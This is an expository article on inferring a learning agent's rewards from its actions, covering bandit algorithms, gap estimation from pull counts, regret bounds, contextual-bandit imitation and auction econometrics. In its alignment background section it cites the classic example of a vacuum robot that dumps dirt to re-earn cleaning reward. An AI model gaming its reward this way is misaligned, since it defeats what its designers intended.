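# Inferring rewards from a learning agent's actions, with and without knowledge of its algorithm

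## Inferring rewards by watching a learner

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, an observer sees the behaviour but not the scores. Most IRL methods assume that the agent already acts optimally or nearly so. This assumption fails when the agent is still learning which actions earn high rewards, as when a new user of a film service samples genres, or a laboratory program tests battery-charging protocols to find the one that makes a battery last longest.

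The agent under observation is usually called the demonstrator. A demonstrator that is still learning makes choices that look like mistakes, and an observer who treats them as settled preferences will misread them. These choices also carry information that an expert's choices lack, because the time a learner spends on a poor option often depends on how poor it is. To use that information, the observer has to assume something about how the demonstrator learns. It can assume only that the demonstrator learns well, so that its average loss approaches zero over time, or it can assume a particular learning algorithm and use its rules to infer the rewards. The first assumption is hard to get wrong, but the observer can often infer little from it beyond the preferred option. With the second, the observer can also estimate how much worse the other options are, though the estimate can be wrong if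 the demonstrator used a different algorithm.

### Where the question came from

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, introduced the IRL problem to AI researchers and included learning agents from the start. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, quote Russell asking whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Later work mostly studied observation after learning. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from observed optimal behaviour and characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. There are always many such functions. For example, a function that gives the same reward for everything makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

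AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, took up IRL because handwritten reward functions are so easy to get wrong. In a standard example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. In the early and middle 2010s, some researchers had a rough plan to collect a large record of human behaviour, infer the reward function behind it, and train an AI system to maximise that function. They knew the plan was naive. One problem was that people often don't know what they want until they have tried it. A 2019 model, the assistive multi-armed bandit, addressed this by having a robot help a person who learns the value of each option only by experiencing it.

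By 2022, however, the default method was to train a reward model on people's stated preferences and then train a neural network against that model, without accounting for the person's uncertainty. Lawrence Chan, the first author of the assistive bandit paper, looked back on it in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still thinks that an observer should model the ways in which people fall short of optimal behaviour, and that learning from experience is one of them. But Chan judges that the insight was not very useful, because modelling human learning explicitly is hard and the paper didn't explain how to build it into a working algorithm. Chan admits that authors can be harsh on their first papers, but few people in AI safety built on the idea, which is consistent with Chan's judgement.

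The theory has developed with little input from practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) is motivated by personalised assistants, which will need to infer what users want in tasks the users have not yet mastered. Other motives have little to do with alignment. Guo and colleagues want to reuse old experiments in which an algorithm searched for the best configuration and only its choices survive. They want to infer how good the rejected configurations were without running everything again. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, worry that somebody could use such inference to expose a user's sensitive preferences. On present evidence, the subject is a branch of the theory of inference with some specialised uses, and developers do not use it to align their models.

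### What an optimal agent gives away

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A demonstrator faces K options, or arms. In each of T rounds, it pulls one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution. It doesn't see what reward the other arms would have given.

The running example has two arms, with mean rewards 0.75 and 0.25. Each reward is Gaussian (bell-shaped) around its mean with variance 1. The demonstrator plays T = 1,000,000 rounds, so log T (the natural logarithm) is about 13.8. The standard deviation of a single reward is twice the difference between the means, so a handful of pulls is not enough to tell the arms apart. Guo and colleagues ran simulations with the same difference and noise, using means of 1 and 0.5.

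Suppose first that the demonstrator already knows each arm's mean reward and pulls arm 1 a million times. The observer can conclude only that arm 1 is at least as good as arm 2, because the demonstrator would act the same way whether the means were 0.75 and 0.74 or 0.75 and −40. The reward function is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single it out. The problem is about as bad as it can be in a bandit, because an optimal demonstrator never pulls the inferior arms.

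Knowing only how the arms rank is enough for an observer who just wants to copy the demonstrator, but not for one who wants to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Suppose the reward from each pull of arm 1 fell by 0.3. The demonstrator should stay with arm 1 if the true means were originally 0.75 and 0.25, but switch if they were 0.75 and 0.74, even though the original ranking is the same in both cases.

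A second ambiguity remains even when the demonstrator is learning. If 10 is added to every reward from both arms, a learner that compares the arms' averages makes the same choices as before, so its actions cannot reveal the common level of the rewards. A learner that starts with a fixed opinion about that level is an exception, at least early on. Guo and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by giving the observer the best arm's mean, but not which arm is best. They note that one could instead drop that assumption and estimate only the differences between arms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards over all actions when they estimate whole reward functions. These are conventions for choosing a zero point, and none of them reveals how far apart the arms are.

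### Gaps, pull counts and regret

Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and μ_best for the largest of the means. The gap of arm a is

Δ(a) = μ_best − μ(a).

In the running example arm 2 has a gap of 0.5 and arm 1 has a gap of 0. The pull count n(a, t) is the number of times the demonstrator has pulled arm a in the first t rounds. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If a_t stands for the arm pulled in round t, then

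R(T) = T × μ_best − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)] = sum over all arms of Δ(a) × n(a, T).

Grouping the rounds by arm gives the second form. For two arms it has a single term, which in the example is 0.5 × n(2, T). The observer sees every pull count but not the gaps.

A demonstrator has low regret (also called "no regret") if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. The exact requirement varies by paper. Petriconi and colleagues bound the expected regret, Guo and colleagues ask for a bound that holds with probability approaching 1, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose basic model has rewards without noise, bound the regret of the actual sequence of actions. An estimator Δ̂(a) of a gap Δ(a) is consistent if its expected error E|Δ̂(a) − Δ(a)| goes to zero as the observed sequence gets longer. Identifiability is a property of the data rather than of the estimator. If the data do not identify the gap,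 no estimator can be consistent for every gap that fits them.

Many learning algorithms also keep track of how far to trust an arm's average reward so far. The basic confidence width for an arm with n pulls is

C = √(2 log T / n).

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, derives it for rewards between 0 and 1, where the average of n independent rewards differs from the true mean by more than C with probability at most 2/T⁴. For the Gaussian rewards of the running example, the bound on this probability is weaker, at 2/T, or two in a million. The width in that example is about 5.3 after one pull, 0.53 after a hundred and 0.05 after ten thousand. Halving it takes four times as many pulls.

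### Low regret on one problem and on every problem

A demonstrator that pulls arm 1 in every round, whatever happens, has zero regret in the running example, but its regret would be 500,000 if the two means were exchanged. Low regret on a single problem therefore does not imply that the demonstrator learned anything. It may have known the best arm beforehand, or have stuck to one arm regardless of the evidence and been lucky. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such a demonstrator in an impossibility proof. It satisfies their definition of no regret both when all the actions give the same reward and when only the first one gives a reward.

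Low regret on every problem is a much stronger demand, and it forces the demonstrator to experiment. Compare the running example with a second problem in which arm 1 is unchanged and arm 2 has a mean of 1.25. A demonstrator with low regret on both must let arm 2's share of the rounds shrink towards 0 in the first problem and grow towards 1 in the second. Only rewards from arm 2 can tell it which problem it is in. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, put this into one inequality:

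(expected pulls of arm 2 in the first problem) × D ≥ kl(p, q).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between arm 2's reward distributions in the two problems, which measures how easily data distinguish them. For Gaussians with variance 1, it is half the squared difference of the means, which is 0.5 here. The numbers p and q are arm 2's expected shares of the rounds in the first and second problems, and kl(p, q) is the same kind of divergence for two coins that land heads with those probabilities. As p goes to 0 and q goes to 1, the right-hand side grows without limit, so the number of pulls of arm 2 must too, even in the problem where it is the worse arm.

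How fast they must grow depends on how strong the guarantee is. Garivier and colleagues consider strategies whose regret, on every problem, grows more slowly than any positive power of T. With unit-variance Gaussian rewards, such a strategy must in the long run pull an inferior arm at least about 2 log T / Δ² times, or about 110 times in the running example. The bound is asymptotic, and Garivier and colleagues point out that the regret of some algorithms stays well below it at any horizon one could test, so 110 is a rough guide to the amount of exploration rather than a strict minimum.

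Low regret on every problem instance thus ensures that the observer sees the inferior arm pulled repeatedly. Whether the number of pulls is related to the size of the gap depends on the algorithm.

### Four learning algorithms

Explore-then-commit pulls every arm N times, then picks the arm with the highest average and stays with it. For two arms, Slivkins bounds the regret in two parts. Exploration adds at most about N. Committing to the wrong arm adds at most about √(log T / N) in each later round, because if the arms are further apart than that, the worse one is unlikely to have the higher average. Balancing the two parts gives an N of roughly T^(2/3) and regret of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, that means about 10,000 pulls of each arm and a regret of about 5,000, or 0.005 per round. The algorithm fixes N before any rewards arrive, so with a gap of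 0.1 it would still pull the worse arm 10,000 times and, almost certainly, commit to the better one. Guo and colleagues use explore-then-commit as their counterexample because its regret is low on every problem, yet its actions do not show how large the gap is.

The other three algorithms adjust their exploration to the rewards they receive. This lowers their regret, since an algorithm with a fixed exploration schedule cannot in general do better than about T^(2/3), as *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains. It also lets an observer infer the gap from their actions.

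Successive elimination pulls each surviving arm in turn. It permanently drops an arm once that arm's average plus its confidence width falls below another arm's average minus its width. With two arms, both have the same width C while they survive, so the algorithm drops arm 2 when its average is more than 2C below arm 1's. If the averages equaled the means, this would happen after 8 log T / Δ² pulls of each arm, which is about 440 for a gap of 0.5 and about 11,000 for a gap of 0.1.

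The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) never drops an arm. In each round it pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and confidence width. The sum can be high because the arm's rewards have been good or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and Slivkins remarks that either is a fair reason to pull it. In the running example the two arms' sums stay close, so near the end 0.25 + C(2) is about equal to 0.75 + C(1), where C(1) and C(2) are the arms' confidence widths. Solving this gives about 108 pulls of arm 2. If the gap between the arms' mean rewards were 0.1, it would give about 2,500. These figures again ignore noise, which is considerable. After 108 pulls, arm 2's average still has a standard error of about 0.1, and the count varies a good deal from run to run.

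Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of the width. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, given the rewards so far. In each round it draws one value per arm from these distributions, pulls the arm with the largest draw and updates that arm's distribution with the new reward. It therefore pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the rewards so far. Suppose the algorithm started with a flat prior over the means, has measured arm 1 accurately at 0.75, and has seen an average of 0.25 from arm 2. The chance that it pulls arm 2 next is 16% after 4 pulls of arm 2, 0.6% after 25 pulls, and about three in ten million after 100.

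Slivkins proves two bounds on expected regret for both successive elimination and UCB. One is of order √(K T log T) and holds uniformly over all problems. The other is of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms, which is much smaller when the gaps are large. Thompson sampling also reaches the logarithmic rate. A regret guarantee alone therefore does little to distinguish these algorithms, although their traces differ. If an observer sees 440 pulls of arm 2 from a successive-elimination learner, but assumes the learner is UCB and uses only the count, the observer will estimate the gap at about 0.25, half the true value.

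### What the observer knows, and what it is after

That error is a risk for an algorithm-specific estimator, which uses the known rules of the demonstrator's learning algorithm. An algorithm-agnostic estimator avoids this error because it assumes a performance guarantee, such as low regret, rather than a particular algorithm. Between these two cases, an observer may have partial knowledge of the algorithm. According to Guo and colleagues, an observer that knows the demonstrator runs UCB, but not the constant in its confidence width, can still recover the gaps up to one common factor. It can tell, for example, that the second arm is twice as far behind the best arm as the third is. In the grey-box setting of Petriconi and colleagues, the observer does not know the exact algorithm, but it knows that the demonstrator chooses at random in a way that stays close to a certain family of rules, and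 it can estimate the choice probabilities.

How much an observer can honestly claim to know about the learner's algorithm depends on the case. Guo and colleagues defend their assumption on the ground that the algorithm is often documented in automated experiments, but no such record exists for a person choosing films.

The observer's aim matters as much as its assumptions. The easiest aim is to identify the best action, which requires only a ranking. Guo and colleagues pursue a harder target, the true gaps between the arms' means. Petriconi and colleagues instead try to infer the demonstrator's internal estimates, which are its current estimates of the arms' means and may be wrong. They argue that these estimates drive the behaviour of a demonstrator that is still learning, and that without further information an observer can learn nothing else about the rewards from its actions. Even the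 internal estimates can be inferred only for a while. Once a Thompson sampler's chance of pulling arm 2 has dropped to a few in ten million, it appears always to pull arm 1, whether its estimated gap is 0.5 or 0.6.

The two targets, the true gap and the demonstrator's internal estimate of it, can differ by chance. Suppose a UCB demonstrator's rewards from arm 2 have run high, so that its average for that arm is 0.35 instead of 0.25. It behaves as if the gap were 0.4 and pulls arm 2 about 170 times instead of 108. An observer who knows the algorithm can infer the 0.4 but not the true gap of 0.5, because the high rewards affect the actions only through the inflated estimate. The observer's error about the true gap therefore combines its own error about the internal estimate with the demonstrator's error about the gap. The demonstrator's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the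 pull count, so its estimate converges to the true gap if it keeps returning to the inferior arm. A low-regret learner rarely pulls that arm, so convergence is slow. In the running example, the estimate and the true gap typically still differ by about 0.1, a fifth of the gap, after a million rounds.

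## What low regret alone reveals

An observer who only wants to know which action is best needs no assumption beyond low regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer predict, in every round, a reward of 1 for the demonstrator's last action and 0 for every other action. They score the predictions by best-response error, the reward an agent loses by acting on the observer's latest prediction instead of taking the best action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator's regret is at most f(T), the total best-response error over T rounds is at most 1 + f(T).

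The proof takes three lines. Let b be the observer's guess in round 1, before it has seen anything. From round 2 on, its prediction favours the demonstrator's previous action, so the total error is

[μ_best − μ(b)] + [μ_best − μ(a_1)] + … + [μ_best − μ(a_(T−1))].

The first bracket is at most 1. The remaining brackets add up to the demonstrator's regret over its first T − 1 rounds, which is at most f(T) because no bracket is negative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume rewards without noise and leave open whether their results extend to noisy ones. The result here also holds for noisy rewards, since the proof uses only the means. In the running example, UCB pulls the worse arm about 110 times and has a regret of about 55, so an observer who copies it loses at most 56 in a million rounds.

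Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer who wants to give one answer at the end can name the action its predictions favoured most often. With K actions, that action was the favourite in at least T/K rounds, so its gap times T/K is at most the total error. In the running example, the named action is within about 0.0001 of the best one.

The guarantee is less certain when the demonstrator moves between states, as in a game, where each action also affects what comes next. The observer remembers the demonstrator's last action in each state and predicts that it is the best one there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the bound |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, but justify it only with a one-sentence analogy to the proof above.

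Taken literally, this bound can fail, because the error is defined by replaying the whole episode under the observer's predictions. Suppose one door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every round, another leads to a room that gives 0, and neither room has an exit. A demonstrator that takes the good door at once has no regret. The observer has to predict a door before it sees that move, and if it picks the wrong one, the replay loses almost T, while the bound allows only 3. The argument works if errors count only at the states the demonstrator visits and no single wrong action reduces long-run reward by more than 1. The observer then guesses only on the first visit to each state. On later visits it repeats an action the demonstrator has already taken there, and any loss from that action is already part of the demonstrator's regret.

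### Imitating a learner when no situation repeats

Copying the last action doesn't help in a contextual bandit, where the arms' descriptions change every round and the observer has to generalise from old rounds to new ones. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, study a linear version. Each arm has a list x of d numerical features, and its mean reward is the weighted sum ⟨x, θ*⟩, where θ* is a fixed list of weights that the demonstrator has to learn. The observer sees the features and the chosen arm in each of N rounds.

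The method, suffix imitation, discards an initial burn-in period, when the demonstrator is still exploring heavily. The observer then looks for weights θ̃ whose highest-scoring arm matches the demonstrator's choice in as many of the remaining L rounds as possible. The main assumption is that after the burn-in, the demonstrator's probability of picking a wrong arm is at most η in every context, where η is below one half.

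To see why one half is the threshold, take a context in which the demonstrator errs with probability e. A rule that picks the best arm disagrees with the demonstrator with probability e. A rule that picks any other arm agrees with it with probability at most e, and so disagrees with probability at least 1 − e. Each context that a rule gets wrong therefore raises its chance of disagreement there by at least 1 − 2η, so a rule that matches the demonstrator about as well as possible can be wrong in only a small share of contexts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward the fitted rule loses per round on new contexts is at most

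C / (1 − 2η) × √[(d log K × log L + log(1/δ)) / L],

where C is a constant. A longer burn-in lowers η but leaves fewer rounds to learn from. If the demonstrator's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the best arm leads by some minimum gap in every context, and the burn-in is a fixed power of N below N itself, the loss shrinks roughly as √(d log K / N). The demonstrator's own average regret shrinks at about the same rate in N, although it sees the rewards.

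Kong and colleagues argue that standard low-regret algorithms satisfy their assumption, but the assumption is stronger than low regret. Low regret limits the total number of serious errors, while the assumption must hold in every late round and every context. For example, a demonstrator with 200 arms could pick at random in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and almost always pick the best arm otherwise. Over N rounds, the random picks add regret only of order √N, but each has a 99.5% chance of being wrong. They would do the method little harm, since they make up only 1% of the first 10,000 rounds. A weaker assumption about average errors would therefore probably be enough.

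The minimum gap matters too, because when two arms are nearly tied, a good learner can keep choosing the wrong one almost half the time with hardly any regret. The experiments don't guarantee a minimum gap, since they draw the features of 200 arms from a continuous distribution, so two arms can be arbitrarily close to tied. The method still worked. With 50 features and up to 10,000 rounds, an observer who imitated the whole record estimated the weights worse than the demonstrator did. An observer who discarded the first N^0.9 rounds, about 4,000 out of 10,000, did much better in long records and came close to the result of the best burn-in chosen in hindsight, which roughly matched the demonstrator's accuracy. The theorem explains little of this success, because even with C = 1 and η = 0, its bound at that size is about 0.6, and the largest possible loss is 2.

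Nobody can check the assumption directly without knowing the best arms. Kong and colleagues therefore tested whether the demonstrator became more predictable, and found that imitation accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher late in the record than early. This is reassuring but not decisive, since a learner that settled on a bad rule would also be predictable.

Suffix imitation yields a decision rule, which does not determine the rewards. Doubling every weight in θ̃ doubles all the predicted rewards without changing any choice, so Kong and colleagues measure only the error in the direction of θ̃. Their conclusion that the utility function is "entirely recoverable" is therefore too strong and conflicts with their earlier remark that many parameters can explain the same behaviour. Varied contexts can reveal the ratios between weights, because they show how the demonstrator trades one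 feature against another. A plain bandit has no features to trade off, so not even these ratios can be learned.

### Why the size of the gap stays hidden

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that low regret guarantees almost nothing about inferring reward magnitudes. Their proof uses the demonstrator that always takes action 1 and two possible reward functions for two actions: R = (½, ½), under which the actions are equally good, and R′ = (1, 0), under which only action 1 gives any reward. The demonstrator has zero regret and behaves identically under both, so the observer makes the same predictions in both cases.

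Let R_t be the observer's prediction in round t, and let its error be the largest mistake about any action. R and R′ are ½ apart on this measure. By the triangle inequality, the distance from R_t to R plus the distance from R_t to R′ is at least ½. Over T rounds the two total errors therefore add up to at least T/2, so at least one of them is T/4 or more. No predictor can guarantee a total error that grows more slowly than T. The best it can do is predict (0.75, 0.25) in every round, which is wrong by 0.25 under either function.

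Fixing the zero point of the rewards does not help, because both functions already sum to 1. It also does not help to ask only for the behaviour of an agent that chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each reward. Such an agent would take action 1 half the time under R and 73% of the time under R′, so the observer still has to tell the two functions apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do get positive results for demonstrators that choose in this random way, because the demonstrators' choice frequencies depend on the size of the rewards.

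The demonstrator in this proof has low regret only on problems where action 1 is best. A demonstrator with low regret on every problem might have to reveal more.

A demonstrator can have low regret on every problem and still reveal little about the rewards, as explore-then-commit shows. In the version that Guo and colleagues use, the demonstrator first pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) of the T rounds. These pulls carry no information about the rewards because the rewards never influence them. Only the final choice of which arm to commit to depends on the rewards, and with two arms that choice reveals at most one bit.

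From that fact, an observer can learn which arm looked better, but almost nothing about the size of the gap. In the running example, the demonstrator explores for about 10,000 rounds, or 5,000 pulls of each arm, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.02. Even if the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the chance of committing to the wrong arm would be only about three in ten million. An observer who sees the same behaviour in both cases must misestimate the gap by about 0.2 or more, on average, in at least one of them. A longer record makes the gap even harder to infer, because the exploration phase grows and the demonstrator becomes even more certain to commit to the better arm.

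The same comparison extends the impossibility result to real learners. If the observer has to predict the gap in every round, its total error for one of the two gaps is at least about 0.2 × T, even though the demonstrator has low regret on every problem. Estimating the demonstrator's beliefs instead of the true rewards does not avoid the difficulty, because the exploratory choices don't depend on those beliefs either. Petriconi and colleagues, who estimate beliefs, therefore need a further assumption about how beliefs determine the choice probabilities.

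### Estimating the gap from the pull count

Explore-then-commit is a wasteful algorithm, and better ones adapt their exploration to the gap. For algorithms such as UCB and successive elimination, the pull count n of an inferior arm is of order log T / Δ², where Δ is its gap. This suggests an estimator that does not mention any algorithm:

Δ̂ = C₀ × √(log T / n).

Guo and colleagues consider this estimator and reject it, because its error does not shrink as T grows. The reason is visible if one writes the pull count as n = c × log T / Δ², where c depends on the algorithm. Substituting this into the estimator gives

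Δ̂ = (C₀ / √c) × Δ.

Both log T and n drop out, leaving an estimate that is a fixed multiple of the true gap. The estimate is correct only if C₀ = √c. Otherwise, more data make the observer more confident in the wrong value.

UCB with the basic confidence width has c = 2, because it stops favouring the worse arm when that arm's width, √(2 log T / n), has shrunk to about the size of the gap Δ. Successive elimination has c = 8, because it pulls that arm 8 log T / Δ² times. If the true gap is 0.5 and there is no noise, an observer who sets C₀ = √2, the right value for UCB, gets the following results.

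| Rounds T | Pulls of arm 2 by UCB | Pulls of arm 2 by elimination | Estimate for UCB | Estimate for elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 74 | 295 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10⁶ | 110 | 442 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10⁹ | 166 | 663 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10¹² | 221 | 884 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Guo and colleagues also tested the estimator in simulations with a UCB demonstrator, setting C₀ to 0.2, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5. With the basic width, the estimated gap would approach 14%, 53%, 71% and 106% of the true gap in the long run.

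They blame the failure on the estimator, which ignores the algorithm's round-by-round structure. The constant seems to be the more basic problem, because the pull count is enough when the constant is right. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, prove a result implying that UCB's pull count divided by 2 log T / Δ² tends to 1 in probability for a fixed gap and a single best arm. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves the same for Thompson sampling with Gaussian draws and unit-variance rewards. The estimator with C₀ = √2 therefore converges to the true gap for both algorithms, though slowly.

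The estimator depends on the algorithm more than this suggests, because choosing C₀ amounts to assuming a particular algorithm and its settings. UCB and Thompson sampling happen to share a constant, but elimination has a different one, and changing the width changes the constant. For example, in the least exploratory runs of Guo and colleagues' battery-charging simulations, the UCB width is five times the standard deviation of the rewards times roughly √(log T / n). Their reward variance is 0.018, so the right C₀ is about 0.67, and an observer who used √2 would double every estimated gap.

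### A lower bound from low regret on every problem

An observer that needs only a bound on the gap can avoid choosing a constant. It must then make a stronger assumption about performance, that the demonstrator's expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem. UCB, successive elimination and Thompson sampling meet this condition, but explore-then-commit with T^(2/3) exploration does not.

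The argument starts from the inequality of Garivier and colleagues, by which the expected pulls of arm 2 times D must be at least kl(p, q). Compare the true problem with an altered one in which arm 2's mean lies just above arm 1's. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, D is then about Δ²/2. Suppose the demonstrator's regret in the altered problem is of order T^a. It can pull arm 1, which is now the worse arm, only about T^a times, so arm 2's share q of the rounds falls short of 1 by about T^(a−1). In the true problem arm 2's share p is close to 0, and kl(p, q) is then about log(1/(1 − q)), or (1 − a) log T. The inequality becomes

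(expected pulls of arm 2) × Δ²/2 ≥ (1 − a) log T, approximately.

If this holds for every positive a, however small, the expected pulls must be at least about 2 log T / Δ². This is the theorem that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins published in 1985, in its form for Gaussian rewards. They used it to show how low regret can go. Solving it for the gap gives the observer a lower bound,

Δ ≥ √(2 log T / n), approximately.

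This last step is a deduction from the theorem, which concerns the demonstrator's regret, not the inference of rewards. In the running example, the bound is 0.5 for UCB's 110 pulls and 0.25 for elimination's 442. The 0.25 is only half the true gap, so it was wrong as an estimate, but it is correct as a lower bound. The observer did not have to know which algorithm produced the record to obtain it.

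The theorem bounds the expected pull count, but the observer sees the count from only one run. If a few runs with huge counts raised the average, a typical count could be much smaller, and the formula would then overstate the gap. Luedtke, Kaufmann and Chambaz (2016), in *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits*, rule this out in the long run. They prove that, under the same regret condition, a single run's count exceeds any fixed fraction (below 1) of the Lai–Robbins value with probability tending to 1.

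The condition on expected regret is essential. Han studies variants of Thompson sampling that draw from distributions with thinner tails than the Gaussian. These learners rarely return to an arm once it looks bad, and their pull counts for inferior arms can grow as slowly as one likes, so their regret is tiny in a typical run on every problem. The result of Luedtke and colleagues implies that these learners' expected regret cannot meet the stronger condition, so on some problems rare runs with very high regret must dominate the average. If such a learner pulled arm 2 only ten times in a million rounds, the formula would put the gap above 1.66, more than three times its true value. Guo and colleagues define low regret as regret that is low with probability approaching 1, which is too weak to support the lower bound because these learners satisfy it on every problem.

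Even when the condition holds, the bound is exact only in the limit of large T. For Gaussian Thompson sampling, Han gives a sharper formula, which replaces 2 log T with the square of the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability 1/T. At a million rounds, this gives about 90 pulls of arm 2 instead of 110, and the supposed lower bound on the gap is then 0.55, slightly above the true gap. The problem is worse for very small gaps, and *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that the Lai–Robbins bound is of little use for a finite record when some arms are very close to the best. If the arms are exactly tied, the theorem does not apply, yet the formula still returns a positive number. Han shows that under Thompson sampling, the tied arms' shares of the rounds stay random however long it runs. An arm that happened to get 30% of a million rounds would appear to have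 a gap of at least 0.01, so a bound of that size is not evidence of a gap.

The observer must also know how noisy the rewards are. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, with the same means of 0.75 and 0.25. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the theorem for this case, with kl(0.25, 0.75) (about 0.55) in place of Δ²/2. A demonstrator needs only about 25 pulls of arm 2. UCB with the basic width still makes about 110, because its width does not depend on the noise. An observer who knows that the rewards are 0 or 1 and that the best mean is 0.75 can conclude from those 110 pulls only that the gap is at least 0.23. Without noise, as in the basic model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, one pull reveals an arm's value, and the bound no longer applies.

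In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), "every problem" means every problem in a given class, which specifies the reward distributions each arm might have. If the demonstrator knows in advance that arm 2's mean cannot exceed 0.7, and learns that arm 1's mean is 0.75, it has no reason to explore arm 2 any further. The observer then cannot infer the size of the gap from arm 2's low pull count, because the count reflects this prior knowledge. For a person choosing films, the observer would have to know which films the person had already ruled out.

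The condition also gives only a lower bound on the gap, because it limits how little a demonstrator explores but allows it to explore more than it needs to. Consider a demonstrator that first pulls each arm (log T)³ times and then runs UCB, including those pulls in its counts. A power of log T grows more slowly than any positive power of T, so its regret meets the stronger condition. In the running example it starts with about 2,600 pulls of each arm, after which arm 2's width is only 0.10. UCB then almost surely never returns to arm 2, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.25. The lower bound of 0.10 is correct for both gaps, but the two records look the same, so they can't be used to tell which gap is the true one. As T grows, the width left after the forced pulls goes to zero, so the same problem arises for any two fixed gaps. Therefore, no estimator can be consistent for every demonstrator that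 meets the stronger condition.

To put an upper limit on the gap, an observer needs a bound on the regret. With two arms, regret is the gap times the number of pulls of the worse arm, so if the regret was at most 100 and the worse arm was pulled 110 times, the gap is at most 0.91. This limit holds for any T and depends only on the demonstrator's regret on the problem at hand. A useful bound on the regret is hard to find. The uniform guarantee for UCB, of order √(K T log T), is around 5,000 in the running example and would allow a gap of nearly 50. Work on auctions instead treats the regret level as a second unknown and infers it together with the bidder's value.

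## Inferring values in auctions and games without knowing the algorithm

The operator of an auction can work out what a different bid would have won and paid, whereas the observer of a bandit problem does not know what the demonstrator's other choices would have earned. The operator sees every bid and knows the rules, so it can replay each round with one bid changed. It lacks only the bidder's value, which is how much money a win is worth to the bidder. The low-regret assumption then gives an inequality for every bid the bidder could have made. Together these inequalities can limit the value to a range, whatever learning algorithm the bidder uses.

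### The rationalizable set

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) developed this idea for search advertising. Each time somebody searches, the search engine auctions the advertising positions on the results page. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the engine ranks them by their bid multiplied by a score. An advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. This format is called the generalized second-price auction (GSP). Bidding the full value of a click is often a mistake in a GSP, because a lower position may bring slightly fewer clicks at a much lower price. The observer therefore can't read an advertiser's value directly from its bid.

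Let v be the value of a win, q the share of rounds the bidder won, and c its average payment per round. Its average utility is vq − c. For any fixed alternative bid b, the observer computes the share q(b) and the payment c(b) that b would have produced, holding the rivals' bids as they were. If the bidder's average regret is at most ε, then for every b

vq − c ≥ v × q(b) − c(b) − ε.

Rearranging gives

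v × [q(b) − q] ≤ [c(b) − c] + ε.

Both brackets can be computed from the data, so the only unknowns are v and ε. The rationalizable set consists of all pairs (v, ε) that satisfy this inequality for every b.

The set is convex because each inequality is linear in v and ε. If two pairs satisfy an inequality, any weighted average of them does too. The possible values at each regret level therefore form a single interval. Nekipelov and colleagues point out that convexity is special to auctions of this kind, and that in a general game the set can have any shape.

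For a worked example, suppose that the observer considers two alternative bids.

| | Share of rounds won | Payment per round |
|---|---|---|
| Observed bids | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Higher bid throughout | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Lower bid throughout | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The higher bid would have won another 0.30 of the rounds and added 0.24 to the average payment per round, or 0.80 per extra win. A bidder without regret can't value a win at more than 0.80, because it would then have done better with the higher bid. The lower bid would have won 0.20 fewer of the rounds and saved 0.12 per round, or 0.60 per lost win, so the value is at least 0.60. If the regret may be as high as 0.03, the upper limit rises to (0.24 + 0.03)/0.30 = 0.90 and the lower limit falls to (0.12 − 0.03)/0.20 = 0.45. A regret of 0.03 is not small here, since a bidder with a value of 0.70 earns only 0.08 per round.

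Considering more alternative bids narrows the interval, but mainly when regret is low. Suppose a slightly higher bid would have won half the rounds at a payment of 0.275. Each extra win would then cost 0.75, which lowers the upper limit from 0.80 to 0.75 for a bidder without regret. With a regret of 0.03, this bid allows any value up to 1.05, so the limit stays at 0.90. If a bidder without regret makes the same bid in every round, and tiny changes to a bid cause tiny changes in wins and payments, its value must equal the cost of one more win at that bid. Economists get the same estimate by assuming that the bidder has already found its best bid, so their older method is a special case of the regret inequality.

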